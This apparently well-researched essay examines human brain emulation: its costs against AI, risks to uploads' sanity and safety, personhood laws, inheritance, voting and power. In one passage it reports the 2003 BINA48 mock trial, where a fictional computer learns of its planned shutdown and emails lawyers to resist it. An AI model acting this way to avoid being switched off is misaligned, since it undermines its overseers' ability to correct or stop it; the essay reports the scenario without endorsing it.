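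On The Jim Rutt Show, the host objected that people can keep only about seven items in mind and attend to only one thing at a time, and that nobody would have to build an AI with these limits. Hanson answered that people already extend their memories with records and recordings, and that ems wouldn't have to be best at everything. If they were best at a substantial share of jobs, his scenario would play out in those jobs while other software did the rest. But cost matters too, and by the memo's estimate, the chips needed for one upload could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

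In the earlier example, running an upload cost $10 an hour. If an AI can do the same programming for $1, the pay falls towards $1 and the upload can no longer pay for its hardware. Unlike Hanson's ems, which are poor but employed, these uploads would be unemployed and would depend on savings, relatives or public support. Somebody could train a smaller network to imitate an upload at lower cost, but according to the memo, the imitation probably wouldn't stay faithful over months or years.

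An upload short of money might choose to run slowly. On today's chips this would save little by itself, because most of the chips are needed to hold the upload's data. Technicians would have to move the data to cheaper storage between bursts of activity. Below a certain speed, storage would make up most of the cost, and slowing down further would save little. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's middle estimate of that speed as one ten-billionth of human speed, at which an upload running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

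Some work would remain for uploads because customers would want a particular person. Irene's nephew wants to talk to Irene, no matter how well an AI can hold a conversation. But he needs only one copy of her, and since he lives at ordinary speed, he has no reason to pay for her to run faster.

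## Could an upload stay sane, and could it be protected from abuse?

Suppose Irene's upload is conscious and her nephew can afford to keep it running. Slight errors in its update rules could still change its temperament, as a drug might. It would probably make sense in conversation, since people can often think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery.

Drugs for Parkinson's disease show how specific a change in an upload's behaviour could be. Dopamine agonists imitate dopamine, one of the brain's neuromodulators, and help patients move. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17.1% of those taking these drugs, compared with 6.9% of the others. A survey taken at one moment can't prove that the drugs were responsible, but the behaviour often fades when doctors reduce the dose. Engineers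 might cure an upload by correcting a number, but somebody would have to notice the problem first, and patients often don't regard the gambling as a symptom.

Small errors can also build up. If a mistake in the rules makes some synapses 0.01% too strong every day, then

strength after n days = correct strength × 1.0001ⁿ

After a month the error is 0.3%, but after ten years it is 44%. If the daily errors were random instead, most would cancel out and the typical error after ten years would be about 0.6%. A slight bias in the rules is therefore much more dangerous than noise of the same size. Real brains have mechanisms that pull activity back towards a normal level. A good model would copy them, but modellers could get those wrong too.

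### A body and company

An upload needs a simulated or robotic body, and a crude one might cause distress. Most people who lose a limb still feel it, often painfully, and an upload that received no signals from below the neck might feel its whole missing body in a similar way.

People with locked-in syndrome are awake and aware but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate by moving their eyes. Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed members of a French patients' association. Of the 65 people whose answers they could use, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy, and those who had lived with the condition for longer were more likely to be happy. This is encouraging, but nearly half of the people invited didn't reply, and the unhappiest may have been the least likely to. The survey suggests that Irene could adapt to being unable to move, but it doesn't show that she could adapt to having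 no body, because locked-in patients can usually still feel their bodies and hear their families.

Experiments on sensory deprivation seem more relevant. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students $20 a day to lie in a small room wearing frosted goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. Most gave up within a few days, and many hallucinated. But when Orne and Scheibe (1964) showed volunteers a "panic button", asked them to sign an alarming release form and then put them in an ordinary room, the volunteers reported many of the same symptoms. Some of the original effect may have come from what the students expected.

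The evidence on isolation is stronger. Kaba and colleagues (2014) studied New York City's jails and found that 7.3% of admissions included time in solitary confinement, but those admissions accounted for 53.3% of acts of self-harm. Jails often isolate people who are already in trouble, but the link remained after the researchers adjusted for serious mental illness and other differences. Company helps, but doesn't protect everyone. When six volunteers spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, one had symptoms of depression for most of the mission and only two had no psychological problems.

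These studies cover hours, months or at most a few years. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would spend six weeks alone if its only companion took an hour for lunch. Its operators could avoid this by slowing it down whenever it had nobody to talk to, which is one reason to want a right to run at ordinary speed. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Sandberg suggested such a right in a 2013 talk, so that uploads could take part in the society around them.

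### Very long lives

The oldest person on record died at 122, so nobody has observed how a human mind behaves beyond that age. If technicians scan Irene at 80 and run her upload at 1,000 times human speed, the upload will reach a subjective age of 122 in about 15 days.

Some mental ageing comes from failing cells and blood vessels, and engineers could leave those failures out of an upload. Some may come from learning itself, as habits and memories pile up and make new skills harder to acquire. Hanson expects this second kind of ageing to end an upload's career by making it inflexible. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, explains that such an upload would either retire on savings or be erased. Nobody has been able to separate the two kinds of ageing in people, because every old mind we know of has an old brain. Technicians could restore a younger saved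 version of Irene, but she would lose everything since the save, perhaps including her nephew's wedding.

An upload might also get bored. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would become unbearable for anyone with a recognisable human character. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir of life has kept at 42 for 300 years. Everything that could happen to a woman like her has already happened, so she stops taking the elixir and dies.

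Williams thought that people have reason to continue living because of what he called categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or raise a child, which don't depend on assuming they will be alive anyway. If Irene's character stays the same, she will eventually satisfy or exhaust these desires. If it keeps changing enough to supply new ones, the person enjoying life in a thousand years may be so different that Irene has little reason to look forward to that life now.

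John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that many pleasures are repeatable. People don't permanently tire of music, food, sex or friendship as long as they take breaks from them. Character also changes a great deal between the ages of 10 and 80, and few people regret having grown up. Forgetting would help too, since an upload with a human-sized memory couldn't remember every concert it had been to. These replies make a life of several thousand years seem bearable for at least some people. Williams's argument is more of a threat to an upload that, unlike Elina Makropulos, cannot choose to stop living.

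Engineers could also remove boredom directly. But boredom helps people notice when what they are doing isn't worth their time. An upload without it might contentedly sort the same files for a century, so its employer would have an obvious interest in making the change.

### The first human emulations

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which we should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. An experimenter could give the emulated mouse virtual painkillers. Making virtual animals accurate enough to replace real ones would take many experiments on real animals.

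Caution is much more expensive when the failed emulations are human. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's warning that if it would be wrong to let a biological patient die, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories might accumulate damaged emulations that they could neither cure nor delete. If an emulation's data takes up four petabytes and storage costs $20 a terabyte each month, keeping it paused costs about $1 million a year, compared with about $350 million to run it. A paused emulation doesn't suffer, but its survival depends on someone paying for storage until a cure exists.

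The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks nobody should make conscious software. He compares it to engineering infants with mental disabilities to study them. The first conscious machines would probably have many defects, would experience them, and would have no representative on any ethics committee. Sandberg is more willing to proceed but shares the worry about early failures. "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses," he says in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

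*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional company that builds Emma, an emulation that combines the scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind is incoherent at first, then resembles a dream or psychosis, and becomes stable only after millions of years of simulated brain activity. The company deletes many versions of her along the way. It deceives the later ones about whether they are in the real world and erases their memories when they give the wrong answers.

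The story's numbers are not a forecast. At one stage Emma lives through about 10 million years of experience in under two years. At five times human speed, which is about the limit for today's chips, that would take at least a million copies running at once. An upload of Irene would also start from a single brain that already worked, so it might need far less adjustment. But Bradley and Saad's argument applies even if only a few versions fail. Deleting a failed version may wrong it, and giving a later version a pleasant life doesn't make up for what an earlier one suffered.

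They think it would be unreasonable to give Emma less than a 1% chance of having interests like a human's. Suppose a laboratory runs a thousand faulty versions of Irene for a week each. If they are conscious, they would experience a total of 19 years of confusion and perhaps pain. If the chance that they are conscious is only 1%, the expected total is still about ten weeks. The laboratory could reduce this by running each version for a few seconds and checking it for seizures before continuing. It could also watch for brain activity that accompanies pain in people, but Bradley and Saad warn that a malfunctioning emulation may be in states that no human brain has ever been in. Linssen and Koene propose using functional tests to decide when an emulation is faithful enough, but each test also requires running the emulation.

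Irene can consent to the scan and write down in advance when technicians should pause or delete a damaged version of her. If the upload is Irene, this resembles the instructions patients leave before surgery. If it is somebody new, she has agreed to the risks on another person's behalf. No document could make her consent to the first attempt well informed, because nobody would know what it feels like to be a slightly faulty human emulation.

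### A mind that someone can copy

An upload that stayed sane would still depend on whoever ran its computer. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) imagines a genie who will bring a frozen embryo to life, on condition that a man called Balthasar controls an implant in the resulting person. The implant would let him change that person's mood and intelligence, or kill them. It would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone is just, but not in a world of sadists. Chomanski thinks creating an emulation is similar, so whether it is permissible depends on what we can expect other people to do with their power over it.

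By his account, someone is more vulnerable if they need something badly, few others can supply it, and those few are free to refuse. An upload needs a computer at every moment. If a single company has the right hardware and can switch it off at will, the upload is as dependent as a small child and won't grow out of it.

Being stored as a file exposes an upload to further dangers. Sandberg points out that anyone with access to the system could erase or alter an upload, or copy it without leaving a trace. Unlike kidnapping, copying an upload leaves nobody missing. If thieves copy Irene's upload, the original is still there when her nephew rings on Sunday, and neither of them may ever learn that another Irene exists. Hanson expects most uploads to fear this kind of theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and the loss of what they had invested in their own skills.

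An owner could also exploit an upload without hurting it. Emma's company finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so it keeps returning her to that state. She never has the holiday, and she can't complain about yesterday because she doesn't remember it. In a 2010 paper on groups of cooperating emulations, Carl Shulman describes testing copies of a saved mind in staged situations to learn exactly where its loyalties lie. *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Hanson's blog, says he also suggested that members of such a group could agree to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state, so that their values don't drift. An inspector might not be able to tell a willing worker from a captive who had been repeatedly reset.

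Caplan has asked why an owner wouldn't use pain to make an upload work. Hanson replied on Econlib that most people in history weren't slaves, even when competition was strong, and that slaves driven by torture haven't been spectacularly productive. That is some reason to expect employers to prefer other methods, but it doesn't protect uploads from people who want revenge or enjoy cruelty, since they don't care how much work gets done. A biological victim eventually dies, but a tormentor could restore an upload from a saved file, run it faster than real time, and continue for as long as the computers lasted.

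At first the cost of running an upload would help protect it, because few criminals could spend $40,000 an hour on a victim. But if the cost halved every two years, it would fall to about a dollar an hour in 31 years, and a stolen file would still be usable then. Nobody could cancel a stolen copy of Irene the way a bank cancels a stolen card, so her file's protection would have to withstand decades of improvement in attackers' tools.

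Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risks of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing time, but it could destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. Publishing emulation software openly makes emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness. Their analysis is hard to apply to a personal decision about being uploaded, because that depends on the security of computers several decades from now.

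### How large the harm could be

Writers on suffering risks, or s-risks, worry about futures that contain far more suffering than Earth has ever seen. Uploads could lead to such a future, because copying a mind also copies its capacity to suffer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. If one in 10⁴⁵ of those lives were spent in torment, 10¹³ people would suffer, more than 80 times the roughly 117 billion people born so far.

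Bostrom's figure estimates what a civilisation could support if it spread across galaxies and used their matter and energy for computing. It doesn't measure how likely anyone is to do this, or how they would treat the people they made. But in a population that large, even a very low rate of abuse could mean a large amount of it. Control could also last longer than it does under dictators, who eventually die. Someone who ran a virtual world could restore it to an earlier state whenever its inhabitants began to organise against them.

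### Encryption and secure hardware

Sandberg suggests encrypting emulations, running them on tamper-resistant hardware, and giving uploads legal protection or ownership of that hardware, since it is in a sense their body. Encrypting a stored emulation takes little computation and works well. Keeping it encrypted while it runs is harder, because ordinary computers have to decrypt data before they can use it.

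One solution is a chip with a sealed section that even its owner can't read. Manufacturers already sell these, but they have had serious flaws. In 2018 researchers demonstrated an attack called Foreshadow that could extract secrets from Intel's version. If an upload were spread over 20,000 chips, every chip and every connection between them would have to be secure. Another solution, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it can make a program thousands of times slower. Even a thousandfold slowdown would raise the price of a year of Irene's life from $350 million to $350 billion.

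Tamper-resistant hardware can also erase its contents when somebody tries to open it. This is sensible for a bank's encryption keys, but it would kill Irene unless she had a backup, which thieves could try to steal. And no hardware can stop the company that owns the building from turning off the power.

### Control over one's own copies

Irene could split the key to her file among five people, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any three of them could combine their shares to recover the key, but two shares would reveal nothing about it. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of being robbed or bribed, a thief has only about a 0.1% chance of getting three shares, compared with 5% if one person held the whole key. Her chance of losing the key by accident falls in the same way. But the risks might not be independent, since three relatives who stood to inherit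 from her could easily agree to combine their shares.

A key protects files only until someone opens them. Once a dishonest operator is running a copy of Irene, she has lost control of it. It is also hard to say what she should control. Gizmodo's writer proposed a list of rights for emulations that included copying oneself or refusing to be copied, and later added that the rules should stop people from enslaving their own copies. If Irene's copy has lived apart from her for ten years, a right to delete it would be a right to kill another person, though she can reasonably claim a veto over making new copies.

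### Watching the computers

Large computing centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An upload running on twenty thousand GPUs at 700 watts each would draw 14 megawatts, about as much as ten thousand American homes. Chomanski suggests that investigators could look for secret emulation laboratories by their energy use, and adds that a project with many staff would struggle to stay secret. But if hardware became a thousand times more efficient, an upload would need only 14 kilowatts, about as much as five kettles, and inspectors could no longer find it by its energy use.

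Even in a large centre, the electricity bill doesn't show whether the machines are running a captive upload or forecasting the weather. Inspectors would need to see what the machines are computing, which conflicts with encryption. Stronger encryption would better protect Irene's private thoughts, but it would also make it easier for a criminal to hide a stolen copy of her. As a compromise, chips could report which approved program they are running without revealing its data, but everyone who made or sold suitable chips would have to cooperate.

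A reliable test for suffering would help inspectors, but *The problem of artificial suffering*, a forum post on Metzinger's work, notes his concern that malicious people could misuse the same knowledge. Inspectors might also do their job badly. Chomanski cites several studies that found child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and reports little solid evidence that the boards overseeing research on people protect participants. These findings are a reason not to assume that a new inspectorate would work, but they don't prove that it couldn't, because they concern existing institutions.

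### A right to stop

An upload with a guaranteed way to end its own life could escape both Williams's tedium and most kinds of coercion. The hardware might include a command that the upload could always give and the operator couldn't block. The command should probably pause the upload before erasing it, since a person in temporary despair might later be glad to be alive. In Bruno and colleagues' survey, 7% of the locked-in patients wanted euthanasia, and a rule against ending one's life would have kept them alive against their wishes.

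Any pause or waiting period would have to be measured in the time the upload experiences, because 24 hours by our clocks would last more than two and a half years for an upload running at 1,000 times human speed. The right also has to include a decision about backups. If Irene stops but her saved file survives, someone could start her again the next morning with no memory of having wanted to stop.

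A stolen copy would need the command most, but thieves would be the least likely to install it. They could also restore a version from before the upload gave up hope. The right to stop is a strong safeguard for uploads run by honest people, and it is easy to provide, but it doesn't replace keeping the file secure.

### Criminal law and competing protectors

Governments could require a licence to make or run emulations, and punish people who abused them. This presupposes that the law counts an upload as a possible victim. Chomanski expects powerful interests to try to capture the licensing body, and thinks a complete ban would push the work into a black market. Punishment deters people only if they expect to be caught, and copying an upload leaves few traces. The person who stole a copy, the computers running it and the original upload might also be in three different countries.

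He prefers to let uploads choose their protectors. They could pay competing security companies out of their earnings, or choose which country to belong to and pay taxes there. A company that treated its clients badly would lose them to a rival, which would have a financial reason to look for mistreated uploads. He admits that the scheme is only a sketch. It also assumes that uploads earn money and can leave. They may not earn money if AI does the same work more cheaply, and a captive copy has no income and no way to contact a rival company.

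For emulations that can't speak for themselves, such as those of animals, Chomanski would let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. An outsider might then profit from letting the abuse continue until it was worth suing over, so he suggests that liability insurers could police the system. The same arrangement might suit a damaged human emulation. A person who believes that the upload will be them could also sign a contract with a protector before the scan, while they still have a lawyer, money and a body that nobody can copy.

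## What would the law make of an upload, and could the first ones entrench themselves?

Under present law, Irene would be dead long before her upload first spoke. Most American states follow some version of a 1981 model statute, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which counts a person as dead once either their circulation and breathing or their whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. Destructive uploading meets both tests. A lawyer could argue that the brain's functions had resumed on a computer, but the statute concerns the organ itself, which nobody could restart.

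Once a doctor certifies Irene's death, her pension stops, and her sister and nephew inherit whatever her will leaves them. If she was married, her husband becomes a widower and may marry again. The upload inherits nothing, because it isn't a legal person. Irene may have signed a contract obliging the company that scanned her to run the upload, but only her executor or a trustee could enforce it. The European Union's data protection regulation wouldn't help, since it doesn't cover the dead. If someone deleted the upload, a prosecutor could at most charge them with damaging somebody's property or data.

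Reversing a declaration of death is hard even for people who still have a body. Donald Miller disappeared from his home in Ohio in 1986, and a court declared him dead in 1994. He turned up later and asked the court to reverse the ruling. In 2013 a judge told him in person that he was still legally dead, because Ohio allowed only three years for a reversal. Irene's brain might spend fifty years in storage before anyone could run it, which would be far too long under a limit like Ohio's.

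### Scanning someone who is still alive

Technicians who pumped preservative into a living Irene would be killing her, and a victim's consent is generally no defence to murder. Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour, tested a similar point in California. He wanted a cryonics organisation to freeze him before the tumour destroyed his mind, so he asked the courts to protect whoever helped him. An appeal court refused in 1992.

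Assisted-dying laws leave little room for brain preservation. In Oregon, a doctor must expect the patient to die within six months, and the patient must take the drug themselves. Nobody else may inject them with anything lethal, so Nectome's team would have to wait until Irene's heart had stopped. Canadian law is looser and lets a doctor or nurse practitioner give an eligible patient a substance that causes death. Read literally, that could include preservatives given under anaesthetic, but practitioners must also follow medical standards, and no standard provides for this. If Irene were healthy and wanted to be uploaded, she wouldn't qualify in either place.

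If legislators ever accepted that an upload is the same person as the original, the technicians who made it could argue that nobody had died. If the upload failed to run, a court would have to decide what they had done.

### From a mock court to real legislatures

In 2003, Martine Rothblatt argued in a mock trial at an International Bar Association conference in San Francisco that a company should not be allowed to switch off its computer. In the scenario, the customer-service computer, BINA48, learns from internal memos that its owner plans to switch it off and reuse its parts, and it emails lawyers for help. The jury, drawn from the audience, sided with the computer, but the judge set the verdict aside and recommended leaving the question to the legislature. Rothblatt's robot head was later given the same name.

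Legislatures have begun to consider whether AI can be a legal person, and those that have decided have said no. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a survey, counts bills in twelve American states since 2022 that would deny AI legal personhood, declare it non-conscious or do something related. It lists four that have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. North Dakota probably doesn't belong on the list. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, the law professor Matthew Liebman (2026) found that legislators there removed the ban on AI personhood before passing the bill and kept only a general definition of "person".

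| State | What cannot be a legal person | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI, inanimate objects, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" | law since July 2022 |
| Utah | AI, inanimate objects and nine other categories, from plants to weather | law since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware, any type of machine | law since April 2026 |
| Ohio | any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike thinking | three committee hearings in late 2025, no vote listed by August 2026 |

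Tennessee's bill passed by 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but that bill seems to have stalled. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to revive some of his ideas in new versions, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. A Kentucky representative plans a bill for 2027, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

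The sponsors were not thinking about copied human brains. Idaho's sponsor told her colleagues about a push to give farm animals rights and about a proposed robot-staffed brothel in Texas. Maynard wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for car crashes. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he compared AI to a hammer. One of Tennessee's sponsors, quoted in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), wanted a line between AI and "God-created life".

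### Would the wording cover Irene?

A Tennessee bill would almost certainly exclude an upload from legal personhood, since an upload is a program running on hardware. LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the original bill also defined "life" and limited "natural person" to living members of our species, but the Senate cut those definitions before passing it.

Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also cover Irene's upload. It defines AI by what it can do, such as learning or solving problems by computation, so it makes no difference that her abilities came from a brain. The upload would count as nonsentient "for all purposes" under state law. It could not marry, run a company or own anything. If it earned money by tutoring, the fees would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

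Idaho and Utah are less clear because neither state's law defines artificial intelligence. Irene's lawyer could argue that her intelligence is natural because it developed in a brain for eighty years before technicians copied it. But both states also exclude inanimate objects, and a court would probably consider a room full of chips to be one. The lawyer might then argue that Idaho only forbids granting personhood, and Irene wants to keep the personhood she has had since birth. That argument would fail in Utah, where officials and courts are also barred from recognising an excluded entity's personhood.

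The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Irene's upload would have her memories but no cells, so it probably wouldn't qualify. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a law review article, compares uploads with embryos, which have human cells but no memories. It notes that Utah's stated policy gives the unborn the same right to life as anyone else.

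Gradual uploading would be harder for the law to handle. In all these states, a woman with chips in place of a tenth of her brain is plainly still a human being, and a computer running her whole mind plainly isn't. None of the laws sets the point in between at which she would lose the right to own her house. A court would probably avoid the question as long as she had a living body.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, sued Utah in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the statute vague and unconstitutional. If the courts struck down the statute, the ban would be gone, but Irene's upload still wouldn't be a person. Liebman knows of no court anywhere that has recognised an AI as a person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it published no documents, and he thinks the announcement was probably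 a publicity stunt.

### Some rights without personhood

Liebman describes two leading theories of what a legal person is. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, so a company or a ship can be one. The bundle theory treats personhood as a set of separate entitlements, such as owning property or suing, and an entity may have only some of them. A legislature that took the second view could ban the torture of Irene's upload and let it own its hardware, without giving it a vote. Animal cruelty laws already protect creatures that cannot own property or sue.

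Ohio's bill would make such a compromise awkward, since a cruelty law makes little sense for something the state has declared unable to feel. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* objects that legislators cannot settle a scientific question by statute. A later legislature can repeal the laws, so The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it objects that they close the question of AI personhood permanently. But an upload with no vote and no right to sue would have to rely on other people to ask for repeal.

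There is also a serious case for refusing personhood. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting it to today's most advanced AI systems would be both unjustified and disastrous. They doubt that artificial neural networks are conscious, given how they are built, and think these systems are a poor fit for personhood because they operate like swarms. Much of the first objection would not apply to an accurate emulation, since it copies the organisation of a brain, but the second would still apply if Irene could be copied as easily as a document.

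### Ten Irenes

The simplest rule for continuity would let an upload take over the original's name, property and debts. In *Virtually Human* (2014), Rothblatt defends a similar rule, which would treat a person and their digital version as one legal person in two places. A court could apply the simple rule without deciding whether Irene had really survived. It works tolerably for a single upload whose original is dead, but becomes hard to apply when the company runs ten copies.

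Suppose Irene leaves $1 million and ten uploaded copies of herself. If the law recognises only one successor, perhaps the copy she named in her will, the other nine remember earning the money but have no claim to it and no legal existence. Lawmakers could put the nine in a line of succession in case the first copy is lost, but each would then gain if the copies ahead of it were deleted.

Equal division would give each copy $100,000. But if one of them then made 90 more copies of itself and the law divided the estate by head, it and its copies would get 91% of the estate. A better rule would make new copies share their parent's portion, so that the group keeps its original 10% and each member has about $1,100. This removes the incentive to multiply, but it doesn't help with things that can't be divided, such as a job, a marriage or custody of a child.

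Company law offers a model worth borrowing. When a European company splits into several, its directors must first draw up a plan that allocates its assets and debts, and creditors can pursue the other new companies if one fails to pay. A law could require Irene to file a similar plan before making any copies. She might give the house to one and the savings to another, with all ten liable for her old debts. But if a thief copied her file, no plan would cover the stolen copy, and it would start with nothing.

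Criminal liability is harder to share. If Irene committed fraud before her scan, all ten copies remember doing it. Imprisoning each for five years would mean fifty years of punishment for one crime, while punishing only one would let nine equally guilty people go free. If one copy commits fraud a year after the split, the other nine are innocent, just as a criminal's twin would be. But a rule that punished only the culprit would be easy to exploit. Irene could plan a fraud, make a copy to carry it out, and have the copy send the money home and delete itself. Conspiracy law might reach the survivors, who would all remember agreeing to the plan. For accidents and debts, it would be simpler to require insurance before each copying.

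### Votes and permission to copy

Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out principles for living with digital minds in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022). They think what a mind is made of doesn't by itself change how much its interests matter. They also think some democratic norms would need to change, because one vote per person, freedom to reproduce and public support for the needy are incompatible once people can copy themselves at will.

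George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Running 537 extra uploads for all of election day would cost about $516 million at $40,000 an hour each, though it would take nearly 11 million GPUs. If the rate fell to a dollar an hour, the same votes would cost less than $13,000.

Allowing one vote for each original person would prevent uploads from gaining votes by copying themselves, and it seems fair while the copies still think alike. But ten copies that have lived apart for decades may have very different views, and each would have only a tenth of a vote. A waiting period before new copies could vote would have to be measured in calendar time, because an upload running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 18 years in less than a week. Even with an 18-year wait, a patient and wealthy group could eventually make enough copies to outnumber its opponents.

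The remaining option is to limit copying. A government could issue permits and require anyone who makes a copy to set aside enough money to support it. It would then be workable to give each upload one vote and to provide public support for those whose money runs out. But whoever controls the permits decides how large each group of voters can become, so a ruling party could use them to favor its own supporters, much as parties now do when they draw electoral boundaries.

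### Who goes first

Schons expects each human scan after the first to cost tens of billions of dollars, and running the upload would add about $350 million a year. At a real return of 3%, paying for that indefinitely would require an endowment of about $11.7 billion. Governments and perhaps a few dozen individuals could afford this. A person with only $10 billion left after the scan would run out of money in about 66 years, unless computing became cheaper.

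The earliest uploads are the most likely to be faulty, so a healthy billionaire would do better to wait while a laboratory tested the method on people who were dying. Those first volunteers would take most of the risk, while any lasting advantage would go to the first people for whom the method worked well.

Kidney dialysis also keeps people alive only as long as somebody pays for a machine. When a Seattle clinic had too few machines in the early 1960s, a committee of local citizens chose among the medically suitable patients, considering their income, education, number of dependants and churchgoing. A public body choosing the first hundred uploads would face the same pressure to favour people like its own members.

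### Owners who never die

Death breaks up fortunes because heirs divide them, governments tax them, and children often manage money worse than their parents did. Under present law uploading changes none of this, because Irene's estate passes to her family. A billionaire could instead put the money in a trust. English and American judges traditionally allowed a private trust to tie up property for no longer than 21 years after the death of somebody alive when it began, but South Dakota abolished that limit in 1983 and other states have since abolished or greatly extended it. Even where the limit remains, it might stop working if the law came to treat an upload as the same living person, because a trust measured by that person's life could last indefinitely.

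How much an undying owner would gain depends on how fast everyone else's wealth grows. Suppose a fortune grows at 3% a year after inflation, and its owner spends none of it:

| Growth of the whole economy | Size of the fortune after 200 years | Its share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 369 times as large | about 7 times as large |
| 3% | 369 times as large | unchanged |
| 4% | 369 times as large | about one-seventh as large |

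The 369-fold increase would not by itself give an owner a larger share of the world's wealth, because the whole economy might grow just as fast. Someone who starts with 0.1% of the world's wealth and beats general growth by one percentage point a year would own about 0.7% after two centuries, which is an enormous amount for one person but not enough for control. A hundred such owners acting together would go from 10% to about 70%. They could hardly keep up that margin, though, because by then most of the world's growth would be their own.

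Running faster wouldn't help an upload much as an investor. At 1,000 times human speed, a return of 3% a year is about 0.003% for each year the upload experiences. Its fortune would grow by about 0.6% in 73 days, which it would experience as two centuries. With so much time to think, it might pick better investments, but it would experience a very long wait to see how they turned out.

Medieval England already had a large landowner that never died, the Church. Lords collected payments when a landholder died and an heir took over, so land given to the Church stopped producing this income. Edward I restricted such gifts in the Statute of Mortmain ("dead hand") in 1279. The Church remained a huge landowner until Henry VIII closed the monasteries and seized their property in the 1530s. Uploads, too, could keep their property indefinitely only if governments protected it, so rich uploads would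 have good reason to seek power over governments.

### Office, loyal copies and hardware

Stalin, Mao and Franco all held power until they died, and their deaths allowed changes that their opponents could not bring about. Uploading would remove this limit on a dictator's rule. In democracies, a lifetime appointment, such as a seat on the US Supreme Court, would become permanent if the law accepted that the upload was the same person.

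Copies could also get round term limits. The US Constitution bars any person from being elected president more than twice. If every copy counted as a new person, a president could govern through a succession of copies. The law could close this loophole by counting all the copies as one person for term limits, even if it counted them separately for everything else.

Rulers depend on police, soldiers and officials who may refuse an order or join a coup. A ruler who could fill these posts with copies of one tested loyalist, or of the ruler, would depend on far fewer people. Copies of an ambitious person might want to rule, but the ruler could keep replacing them with new copies from the same saved file, as in Shulman's teams of emulations.

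Control of hardware could matter sooner. At 14 megawatts per upload, a one-gigawatt computing centre could run about 70 uploads. If the first successful uploads, or the companies running them, owned most of the suitable chips, they could refuse to rent to rivals and decide who was uploaded next. This could happen even if uploads weren't legal persons. Under Ohio's bill, uploads could own nothing and everything they earned would go to the people who operated them, so wealth could become just as concentrated in human hands.

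### Why access might spread

If computing costs halved every two years, the price of running an upload would fall from $350 million a year to $35,000 in about 27 years. Over that period, a fortune whose annual return beat economic growth by one percentage point would increase its share of the economy by only about 30%. The early uploads therefore could not entrench themselves through one generation of investment alone, and would also have to keep others out or seize power.

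Scanning may get cheaper more slowly than computing, because it needs microscopes, chemicals and skilled staff. But companies that had paid to develop the method would want more customers than a few dozen billionaires. The cost of reading a human genome fell from around $100 million in 2001 to about $500 by 2022, though brains are much harder to read, so the price of scanning one may not fall as far.

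Governments might also pay for uploading. In 1972 the US Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, to almost everyone with kidney failure, about a decade after the Seattle committee began choosing patients. Voters found it hard to accept that people would die because they couldn't afford a machine that existed. They might feel the same about uploading if they believed it saved lives. The state would probably have to restrict funding to one upload per person, because if every copy had a right to support, the cost would have no upper limit.

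### Limits on wealth and office

Lawmakers could limit private trusts to a fixed number of years, which would work even if nobody died. They could also impose a periodic tax on owners who never die. Britain already charges many trusts up to 6% of their value every ten years, because property in a trust can otherwise escape inheritance tax. Over 200 years, a 6% charge each decade would reduce the sevenfold rise in the earlier example to a doubling.

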